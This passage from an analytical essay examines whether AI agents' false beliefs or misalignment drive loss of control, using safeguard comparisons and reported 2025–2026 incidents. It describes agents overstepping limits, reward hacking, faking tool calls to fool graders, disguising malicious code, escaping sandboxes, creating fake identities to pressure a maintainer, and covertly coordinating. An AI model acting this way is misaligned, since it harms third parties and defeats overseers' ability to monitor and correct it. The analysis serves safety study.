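Checking works much less well when the checker makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and a checker independently catches 80% of those errors. That leaves 2% of all claims wrong and uncaught. If the checker shares the model's false belief in half of the error cases and catches 80% of the other errors, the figure rises to 6%. Two copies of one model will probably share many false beliefs.

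In the database example, whether these measures would have worked depends on where the false belief came from. If the agent had some sign that the address was doubtful, training it to abstain might have led it to stop and ask. If someone had mislabelled the address, the agent had no reason for doubt, and grounding would have made things worse by making it follow a wrong document. A reviewing model that read the same configuration file would probably have made the same mistake. Looking at a few rows of the database itself would have worked in both cases, because the customer records don't depend on what anyone wrote in the file.

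### Limiting the damage

Other measures accept that an agent will sometimes be wrong and try to keep its mistakes from doing much harm.

One measure is to judge an agent by what it did instead of what it reports. Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench gives agents 657 tasks in simulated business software. After each task, programs check the final state of the software against a list of objectives and a list of guardrails. Objectives are conditions the agent must bring about, and guardrails are conditions that already hold and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task, even if it meets every objective. In the database example, "the test database is empty" would be an objective and "the customer records are still there" would be a guardrail. The agent would fail both and get zero, even though it reported success.

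Such tests are most useful before a company gives an agent real work, because they show how often it breaks something. In live use, the check runs after the agent has deleted the records, so it doesn't save them, but it alerts the company promptly instead of leaving it with a false report.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Stix and colleagues recommend it for preventing loss of control. They distinguish permissions from affordances, the resources and opportunities an agent has for affecting the world. For example, a database connection is an affordance, and the right to delete data through it is a permission. They would first ask whether the agent needs the connection at all, then consider everything the connection makes possible and restrict the permissions accordingly. They focus on these external limits because researchers understand too little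 about how an AI system's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control.

A password that works only on the test database would have prevented the loss, however confident the agent was. The server would have refused the command, and the error message would have given the agent a chance to notice its mistake. But if an administrator had set up the password from the same mislabelled file that misled the agent, it would have opened the live database and the safeguard would have failed too. The drawback of least privilege is that an agent without access to the live database can't repair it either, so people who want more from the agent will be tempted to widen its permissions.

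Human confirmation before irreversible actions can work too, but it depends heavily on what the person sees. A developer who has asked an agent to clear the test database will say yes if the agent asks "May I clear the test database?" They will probably say no if the database server shows them that the command will delete 40,000 customer records last changed two minutes ago. The software also has to force the agent to ask, because, as in the off-switch game, an agent that is certain it has the right database expects no benefit from asking.

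Asking for approval too often would defeat the purpose. If an agent asks 100 times a day and is about to do something disastrous once a month, its overseer gets about 3,000 requests for each one that matters. Few people would read them all carefully, given the tendency to trust automated outputs that the Safety Report describes. It makes sense to require confirmation only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

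Backups make more actions reversible. With a nightly copy, the company in the example loses at most a day of changes to its customer records. But it has to keep each copy for longer than the error stays hidden. If it keeps copies for seven days and the agent's report of success delays discovery for ten, every remaining copy may date from after the deletion. The agent should also have no permission to delete the copies. Backups cannot undo effects outside the data, as with the agent that sent one employee's password information to another.

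Of these measures, only a correctly restricted password would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to notice a problem. Confirmation would have stopped it if the developer had seen facts from the database itself. A backup would have allowed the deletion but prevented most of the lasting loss. All three are ordinary ways to protect databases from human error, and none of them corrects the agent's false belief.

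### What carries over to a misaligned agent

Suppose instead that the agent knows it is working on the live database and deletes it anyway, because doing so serves an aim it acquired in training. Each safeguard depends on an assumption about the agent, and some of those assumptions would no longer hold.

| Measure | What it assumes about the agent | If the agent errs | If the agent pursues another aim |
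| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training and scoring for abstention | It has some sign of doubt and reports it honestly | Helps, except when the agent has no reason for doubt | Little help, since the agent may not be in doubt |
| Grounding in documents | It uses the documents to find out what is true and do what people want | Helps if the documents are right and the agent reads them correctly | Little help, since better information serves any aim |
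| Independent checking of claims | Its errors differ from the checker's, and the checker does not share its aim | Helps to the extent that the errors differ | May help if the checker has its own evidence and a different aim |
| Tests of real outcomes | It behaves in use as it did in the test | Helps for the outcomes that somebody thought to test | Shows what the agent did, but is weaker evidence of what it will do |
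| Least privilege | It cannot go beyond its permissions | Helps if the permissions are right | Helps as long as the limits withstand deliberate effort |
| Human confirmation | It does not control what the person sees | Helps if the facts come from another source | Helps if the person can judge the action without relying on the agent |
| Backups and rollback | It cannot reach the copies, and the harm is to things that can be copied | Helps | Helps on the same conditions, which are harder to guarantee |

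Most of the measures that prevent false beliefs would not contain a misaligned agent. They give the agent better information or teach it to admit ignorance, and a misaligned agent could use the information to pursue its own aim more effectively.

The measures that limit damage carry over much better, because a server that refuses a command does so regardless of why the agent sent it. But they have to meet a higher standard against a misaligned agent. Suppose a permission system stops all but one in 10,000 of the harmful commands an agent might send. An agent that makes 100 random mistakes has only about a 1% chance of sending a command that gets through. An agent that wants to do harm won't choose its commands at random, so the one-in-10,000 rate is a poor guide to how well the system would stop it. Engineers similarly distinguish safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals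 with opponents.

The benefit of combining safeguards changes in the same way. Three layers that each independently stop 90% of accidents would together let through one in 1,000. An agent looking for a case where they all fail would undermine the assumption that the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future, highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions. The system would then not have to defeat the technical limit, because users would have removed it.

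GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that measures that keep an agent within its authorised scope don't necessarily stop it from hallucinating. The model never exceeded its scope in OpenAI's test, yet on about half of the AA-Omniscience questions that it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer.

Claude Mythos 5.1 fits the opposite view somewhat better. It abstains less than Mythos 5, and Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. Google reports that Carbon improved on both counts, making fewer unsupported claims than Argon and overreaching 26% less. But developers change many things between models, so two behaviours that rise or fall together need not have the same cause. The evidence from Astra is more informative, because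 one clear case of the two behaviours changing separately is enough to show that fixing one problem doesn't automatically fix the other.

Even a perfect score on a test of whether an agent stays within its scope is limited evidence. In a change made six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It recommends weighing the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and signs that the model can recognise when researchers are testing it. Such recognition matters much more for a misaligned agent than for a mistaken one. An agent that wrongly believes it is using the test database will make the same mistake whether or not anyone is evaluating it, so evaluations give a fair sample of its errors. A misaligned agent may have a reason to behave differently when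 it thinks it is being evaluated.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a measure meant to deal with both problems. They argue for building Scientist AI, a system that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One part generates theories that could account for the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, and gives its answers as probabilities.

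The proposal treats overconfidence as a danger common to hallucination and misalignment. A system that settles on one plausible theory and ignores the rest will state falsehoods with confidence, and if it acts, it may do great harm on the strength of a mistaken theory about what people want. Scientist AI should instead keep every theory that fits the data and weight each by how probable it is. For a proposed action, the calculation is

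P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over the theories.

Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that the address belongs to the test database and 10% likely that it belongs to the live one. An agent that accepts the more likely explanation would see no danger in the deletion. Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm at about 10%, and software could block any action above, say, 1%. Bengio and colleagues propose using it this way, as a guardrail around other AI systems. The estimate depends on the action's effects and not on the agent's aim, so in principle the guardrail would work equally well on a mistaken agent and a misaligned one.

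Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the approach. Building a working system is difficult because an astronomical number of theories fit any large body of data. Developers would have to train a neural network to approximate the sum, and that network could be overconfident for the same reasons as existing models. The sum also covers only the theories that the system has generated. If the configuration file is correct under all of them, the mislabelled address will look safe.

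A guardrail that blocks any action with at least a 1% chance of harm would still let an agent take 1,000 actions that each have a 0.9% chance. If those risks were independent, the agent would almost certainly cause harm at least once. A much stricter threshold would block a lot of useful work, and companies would be under pressure to relax it.

It may also be hard to keep the system from acting. A model that answers questions becomes part of an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop with tools. If its designers succeeded, Scientist AI would have no aims of its own, but the person who built the loop would supply one. Companies want agents because agents do work, so a system that only answers questions might be safest as a guardrail, a role Bengio and colleagues propose for it. In that role it would compete with other safeguards rather than with agents.

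## What agents that exceeded their instructions believed and did

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 include agents that made mistakes and agents that knew they were breaking a rule. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what each agent believed, whether anyone had told it not to act, and whether it registered that instruction. It also matters whether the agent reported truthfully, and whether people could stop it and undo the damage. An agent's "belief" here means what it wrote in its chain of thought or an assumption implied by its actions. This evidence is imperfect because the written reasoning may not match the process in the model that produced the action.

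### Real systems mistaken for a test

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the live systems of three organisations. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they had access to the real internet.

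One of these cases closely resembles the hypothetical deleted database. According to the Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up target but got into a real business with a similar name, where it copied users' data and erased some records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its task, then stopped. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed later, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system, tried and failed to abort, then read a user's personal information.

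The case of Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a contestant proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string. It published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, whose owners had no connection to the evaluation. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried to get money for a phone number, failed, and found another way to register.

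Mythos 5 reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It carried on after concluding that the environment was staged.

The model may have relied on its prompt, which said there was no internet, and so taken a working website for part of the simulation. But training that rewarded finishing tasks might also have made the model too quick to reach this conclusion, which removed the one objection it had raised. Rerunning the exercise with a correct prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If the model stopped when it was told the internet was real, the false belief would explain the attack.

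IST sees the same dynamic here as in the attack on Hugging Face, because in both cases a model pursued its goal after it had flagged a problem while reasoning. But Mythos 5 concluded that the problem didn't exist, and its prompt didn't limit which systems it could access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clearer instructions and knew that their target was real.

### The false belief behind the Hugging Face attack

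In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 tasks have never been solved by any model.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran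 on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up a check of their transcripts for cheating, so they could have submitted these flags and received full marks. They held back because they believed that a grader would read the transcripts, see that they had cheated and disqualify them.

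The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a grader that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the grading worked. Wijk and colleagues had language models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution or other agents' records. (An agent could have several motives.)

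The agents were wrong about the grader, but they had inferred their belief from the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and their instructions said they would fail if they used another approach. It would therefore be a stretch to call the belief a hallucination in the ordinary sense. The agents then passed the error on. For example, the agent that had founded the main message board told its successor that the grader was strict.

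The agents did correct some of each other's mistakes. One saw a pattern in when their computing environments reset and told others to prepare for the next reset. When the reset didn't come on schedule, other agents quickly rejected the theory. The belief about the grader was much harder to test, because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted an answer.

If someone had told the agents on the first day that nobody would read their transcripts, they would probably have submitted the flags they had worked out and would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. They would still have cheated on the test. So the false belief helps explain why they attacked this target and went to such lengths, but not why they were willing to break the rules.

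### Knowing that the attack was out of scope

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The article drew on Hugging Face's analysis, and a Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, Wijk and colleagues published a report that examined the agents' chains of thought, which contradict the claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

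In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another was probably involved in the attack but vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people into giving access).

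Some agents also treated the message board as an authority. One agent found a private key in some logs and called for containment, but it told the other agents instead of a person. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which it did.

These details complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as The Indian Express summarises it, that the agents in such incidents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks. That view is broadly right about the purpose of the attack, but some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help others cheat. One reasoned that a coordinator expected it to sacrifice itself and that it should "obey collective". These agents weren't pursuing world domination, but they were pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned them.

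The attack seems to have resulted much more from the agents' goals than from a lack of ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and the company's technical report traces similar behaviour back to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which its interface didn't allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

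A later review of the agents' reasoning showed that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the internal model. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent but became more serious. The rewards had favoured rule-breaking that worked, much as the scoring rules Kalai and colleagues describe favour guessing. IST lists the attack under goal misgeneralisation, but reward hacking is a better description because the agents knew how OpenAI wanted them to get the flag and were looking for another way to get credit.

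OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that combined impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. That combination may well be rare, but the underlying behaviour wasn't entirely new, since agents had been leaving each other messages in the same shared software since May. OpenAI also reports that its usual product setup and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on these tasks. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, though the experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself.

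### Altered transcripts and misleading labels

Since the agents thought a grader would read their transcripts, they tried to change what the transcripts showed. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts they examined, or about 7%. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the faked calls they found were small tests like this one, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

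OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the altered transcripts, and the two reports don't resolve the conflict. The graders and monitors may read different logs from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, or OpenAI may not have observed the same cases.

Both reports say the agents mostly tried to deceive automatic graders and showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. In one of the exceptions, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under the label "Temporary CI network diagnostics", apparently to make it look harmless. The agent knew what the code was for, so ignorance doesn't explain the label.

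Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. These analysis agents made errors. One made up differences between two datasets, and another described the mislabelled code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators worried that such summaries were too charitable to the agents under investigation. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is therefore less certain than their finding, supported by direct quotations, that agents knew the attack was out of scope.

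### How long it took to stop them

People had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. By late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the shared software. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents had found another way to communicate by the next day.

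The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In its own report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents noticed that they had lost access, and those quoted in the METR report waited or told the others. But the activity continued, and agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

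OpenAI failed the test described earlier, which is whether people can intervene before the harm becomes unacceptable. It did not conclude that the suspicious activity was probably connected to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face did better, but it intervened only after the agents had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. It could revoke the stolen credentials, but that doesn't undo the exposure of private code.

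The agents often tried to get around automatic security checks that blocked their next step. This is a form of resistance to control, although it differs from defying a person's order to stop. Nobody gave them such an order during the attack, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have obeyed one.

### Cases with thinner records

For several other incidents, the published accounts establish what the agent did but not what it believed.

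The best-known case from 2025 involved the coding platform Replit. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that Replit's agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. This appears to be the deletion that Stix and colleagues mention, after which people easily regained control. The agent had an instruction not to act, and it later admitted to a catastrophic error of judgment. But a model can produce a plausible explanation afterward without having had that thought at the time, so the admission doesn't show whether the agent had lost track of the freeze, misunderstood what its command would do or decided to go ahead anyway.

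Also in 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent noticed it making unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency and open covert network connections, according to the Hindustan Times. A false belief about its assigned task seems unlikely to explain the crypto-mining, but the newspaper does not describe the agent's reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. After noticing unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated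 the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm.

IST reports 17 unsanctioned actions and the Hindustan Times reports 19. Both attribute two to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Claude Mythos 5. Neither account settles whether the agent with the fake identities thought the maintainer was real. If it did, it was knowingly deceiving a person. If it thought the project was part of the test, its case is closer to that of the model that published the malicious package.

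A case inside OpenAI looks more clearly like a knowing violation. According to IST, one of OpenAI's models had an explicit instruction to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could submit them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It presumably noticed that the sandbox was blocking it, but it might still have misread the instruction about where to post. IST's summary doesn't give the model's reasoning.

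Anthropic published another set of cases on 9 October 2026. As Eurasia Review describes them, Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach gated data. Several of these cases occurred during regular use, so the artificial conditions of an evaluation can't explain them all. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but said that alignment training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own". Submitting the form could have been an honest mistake. Working around a restriction is harder to explain as a mistake, although an agent can take a restriction for a technical fault.

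In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after its context (the text it was working from) had been reset, and never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but said it was uncertain. The agent may have lost information about its task in the reset, but that alone would not explain why the copying was meant to be secret.

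### When an agent loses sight of its limits

Ying and colleagues tested what happens when an agent still has its task instructions but has lost the rules limiting what it may do. This can happen when an agent compresses its history during a long task.

Their definition of loss of control requires an observable effect. Let s be the state of the environment, a the agent's action and A_auth(s) the set of actions that the operator has authorised in that state. The agent has lost control, in their sense, if at some step

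a ∉ A_auth(s) and Δ(s, a) ≠ ∅,

where Δ is the resulting change outside the agent, and nothing prevents that change. The agent's intentions don't matter. If it plans a forbidden deletion but the server blocks it, this doesn't count, and neither would the email scripts that nobody ran.

The researchers built simulated workplaces in which they varied how urgent the task was, whether the agent could still see its rules, and whether a forbidden action was available. The task was always legitimate, and the agent always had a permitted way to handle it. They ran five models in six domains, such as sorting email and releasing software, five times under each of the eight combinations of conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. The results below are averaged over both levels of urgency.

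| Can the agent see its rules? | Is a forbidden action available? | Rate of loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros are not very informative, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. In the last two rows, where the action was available, removing the rules raised the rate from 9.3% to 55%. Urgency had a smaller effect. With the rules missing and the forbidden action available, it raised the rate from about 49% to 61%, though one model broke the rules slightly less often under pressure.

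A second study used ten new domains, with high urgency, missing rules and a forbidden action available. Loss of control occurred in 62% of 250 runs. It never occurred when Ying and colleagues repeated the tasks with the rules in view. In four of the domains with the highest rates, they then compressed the history but kept the rules in the summary. The rate was again zero, compared with 87% when the summary left the rules out.

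In one task, the operator told an agent to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live service, but not to do so. If a preliminary check failed, the agent had to wait for the person in charge. The check failed, and the agent whose summary left out the instruction restored the old version itself. The same model asked for permission when its summary included the instruction.

The agent without the instruction treated the absence of a rule as permission. It may not have hallucinated, since it could have done this without stating or assuming anything false about the service. Losing the rule didn't force it to act, and some models are evidently more inclined than others to ask when they have no clear authority. In the ten-domain study, the rate ranged from 30% for one model to 92% for another. Given identical summaries in a content moderation task, one model asked before suspending five accounts,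 while another suspended them without asking.

Missing rules also don't explain every violation. The 9.3% in the first study covers 28 runs in which the agent broke rules it could see. These runs have more in common with the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents discussed the restrictions at length while trying to get around them, so preserving the rules in their context would not have stopped the attack.

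Agents in the ten-domain study did something forbidden in 62% of runs, but their status reports disagreed with the true state of the environment in only 4.4% of runs. An agent can evidently exceed its authority and still describe accurately what it did, which at least gives people a chance to respond.

The percentages don't estimate how often agents lose control in ordinary use. Ying and colleagues deliberately left the rules out of the summaries, and they didn't measure how often real software omits them. The environments were simulated, and nobody tried to stop an agent or reverse what it had done. Deleting three emails counts as much as changing a live service. Most of these events would count only as deviations under Stix and colleagues' definition, and the word "control" in the paper's results does not imply that people could no longer contain an AI system.

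### Sorting the cases

The two best-documented incidents differ in what the agents knew. Mythos 5 published its package after wrongly concluding that the setting was staged, whereas the agents at Hugging Face knew they had no permission. A false belief contributed to both incidents. Whether an agent held a false belief is therefore a separate question from whether it knowingly acted without permission, and both can be true in the same case.

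The last column of the table applies Stix and colleagues' degrees of loss of control. None of the incidents appears to reach bounded loss of control, which requires great damage that is hard to contain. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest, because it continued for days before anyone cut the agents off, but no account of it suggests damage near Stix and colleagues' threshold of $1.4 billion. IST, whose scale runs up to Level 5, places the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK cases at Level 2 because the agents affected real systems and several warning signs appeared together.

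| Case | Did a false belief drive the action? | Did the agent know it was out of scope? | Could people stop and reverse it? | Degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit's deleted database, 2025 | Not settled | It had an instruction not to act, but whether it registered this is not settled | People regained control easily | Deviation |
| Alibaba's ROME agent, 2025 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Deviation, on what is known |
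| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Partly: they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts | Yes, many wrote that it was | Stopped after days; the exposure of private code can't be undone | Deviation, the closest to bounded |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | Yes, it concluded that the setting was staged | Not clearly, though it recognised that a real attack would be wrong | Online for about an hour; it had already run on 15 systems | Deviation |
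| Claude Opus 4.7's deleted records | Probably, since its prompt described a simulation | Not settled | Not settled | Deviation |
| Fake identities in the UK institute's test | Not settled | Probably, unless it thought the maintainer was part of the test | Yes, the maintainer refused the code and the institute ended the runs | Deviation |
| OpenAI model that posted to GitHub | No sign of one | Probably, since it had an explicit instruction | Not settled | Deviation |
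| Anthropic's October 2026 cases | Not settled, and possibly different from case to case | Probably in some | Minimal impact, according to Anthropic | Deviation |
| OpenAI's email-copying scripts, November 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | The agent never ran them, so there was nothing to reverse | Below deviation, since no harm occurred |

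## Whether today's failures predict a later loss of control

Nearly all the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were deviations, which are mild compared with the scenarios that worry Stix and colleagues. These incidents would still matter a great deal if they showed that something much worse was likely. Safety researchers in other industries have long argued about when a small accident predicts a large one.

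A small failure can be an early step towards a large one, which would have followed if a few more things had gone wrong. Strictly speaking, only this kind of small failure is a precursor. The two can also have a common cause, as a damp ceiling and a collapsed roof can both come from rotten beams. Someone who claims that hallucination could cause a disaster has to show that it can be a step towards one, while someone who calls it a symptom has to show only a common cause.

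### Grading a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a programme to identify accident precursors at reactors. Its analysts take an event that did no serious harm and calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had gone wrong and what still worked.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 5% of the time. If both fail, there is a 20% chance that the crew won't restore power before the core overheats. The probability of core damage, given the storm, is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If one generator was already out of service, the probability is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or one in 100. Even if neither event damages the core, the second is 20 times as serious. The first estimate assumes that the generators fail independently, so it would be much too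 low if both drew on the same contaminated fuel.

An agent's false belief can be graded the same way. By the time the developer discovers that the agent has deleted the live database, the deletion has already done most of its harm. Unless the company's records control something much more important, no plausible further failure would turn the deletion into a bounded loss of control, so it isn't a precursor of one.

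Now suppose that an agent helping to run a power grid has an equally false belief about a transmission line. An automatic check misses the resulting command one time in ten, the operators fail to react in time one time in five, and the power cut spreads out of control one time in fifty. The false belief then has a one in 2,500 chance of leading to disaster. If the operators rely on the agent's own report and therefore never react in time, the chance rises to one in 500. Whether a hallucination is a precursor depends largely on what the agent controls and which safeguards remain.

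Someone who calls a failure a precursor, rather than just worrying, should therefore be able to say what else would have to go wrong before people lost control, and roughly how likely that is. They should also expect the loss of control to become less likely if the failure became rarer.

This standard is hard to meet for AI. Nuclear analysts know how a reactor works and have records of how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system would escape control. Uuk and colleagues assessed eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, but declined to combine them into one estimate because there is no validated model of how they fit together.

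### Small accidents and large ones

In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that minor and major accidents have the same causes, and that for each serious injury there are many minor ones and even more accidents that hurt nobody. If he was right, a factory could prevent deaths by reducing its small accidents, and could estimate its chance of a fatal accident by counting them.

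Later safety researchers objected that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Oil refinery workers might mostly get hurt by slipping or lifting something heavy, while an explosion would more likely come from a faulty valve. The refinery could halve its slips without making an explosion less likely. It could even become more dangerous if its managers took the low injury count as proof of safety.

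Small accidents can help predict large ones from the same hazard. A spanner that falls off a scaffold and hits nobody could, with worse luck, have killed someone. Counting dropped spanners therefore helps to estimate deaths from dropped spanners, but not from explosions.

When a chatbot invents someone's birthday, the cause is usually a gap in its knowledge, so the number of such errors is weak evidence about whether agents will knowingly break into other companies' systems. An agent mistakenly sending one employee's password information to another is better evidence about serious future accidents, because the same mistake with more sensitive information could do much more harm. But it isn't evidence about whether agents will resist correction.

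### How much a failure should change one's mind

For hallucination to be a useful symptom, it has to be noticeably more likely if developers can't control what their systems aim at than if they can. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(failure | no control over aims) / P(failure | control over aims).

Suppose someone has a 20% credence that developers lack this control. They think there is a 95% chance that models would hallucinate if developers lack control and a 90% chance if developers have it, because models would have gaps in their knowledge either way. Observing hallucination raises their credence only to about 21%. If they think a knowing violation has a 40% chance of occurring without control and a 5% chance with it, observing one raises their credence from 20% to about 67%.

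These inputs are invented, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Observation | Probability if developers have control over aims | Probability if they lack it | Ratio | Credence in lack of control, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models hallucinate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Hallucination persists despite great efforts to remove it | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 27% |
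| An agent knowingly breaks a rule | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 67% |
| An agent knowingly breaks a rule, and faulty rewards often cause this | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 33% |

Soares would probably prefer the second row, because he argues that developers have tried hard to eliminate hallucination and failed. How much that failure counts depends on how hard they tried. If they had rewarded "I don't know" for years and models still made up answers, the 0.60 should be lower and the evidence would be stronger. Kalai and colleagues found that popular benchmarks reward guessing, which is a reason to raise the number, because a developer with good control over its models could still have rewarded the wrong thing.

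The same doubt applies to knowing violations, as the last row shows. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for breaking rules. If correcting those rewards stopped the violations, even in unfamiliar settings, the violations would be evidence of badly chosen rewards more than of developers' inability to control agents' aims. If the violations persisted after the correction, the third row would be closer to the truth.

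The number of agent runs matters too. Suppose a run contains a knowing violation one time in 100,000 if developers have control and one time in 1,000 if they don't. A violation in a single run chosen at random would be strong evidence that they lack control, because it is 100 times as likely in that case. But at least one violation somewhere in 100,000 runs is much weaker evidence, because there is about a 63% chance of that even if developers have control. It would raise a 20% credence that they lack control to only about 28%. Knowing how many violations occurred would be far more useful, since one would expect about one with control and about 100 without it.

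Further hallucinations of the same kind also add little evidence. Once people know that a model invents birthdays, another invented birthday is hardly surprising, whether or not developers can control the model's aims. Treating 100 hallucinations as independent, and multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.90 for each, would raise a credence of 20% to an absurd 98%. Similarly, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face aren't 700 independent observations, because they ran on two models, worked on similar tasks and read one another's messages.

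Even strong evidence that developers can't control an AI's aims would support only one of the five premises in the argument about future agents. If that premise has a 20% chance of being true, and each of the other four has an 80% chance assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 8%. Observing hallucination raises that to about 9%, and observing a knowing violation raises it to about 27%.

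### A score that predicts simulated failures

A better way to find out whether small failures predict larger ones is to measure both in the same models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, did this with 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 29 tasks to measure 13 "aspects" of behaviour, which they grouped into three factors:

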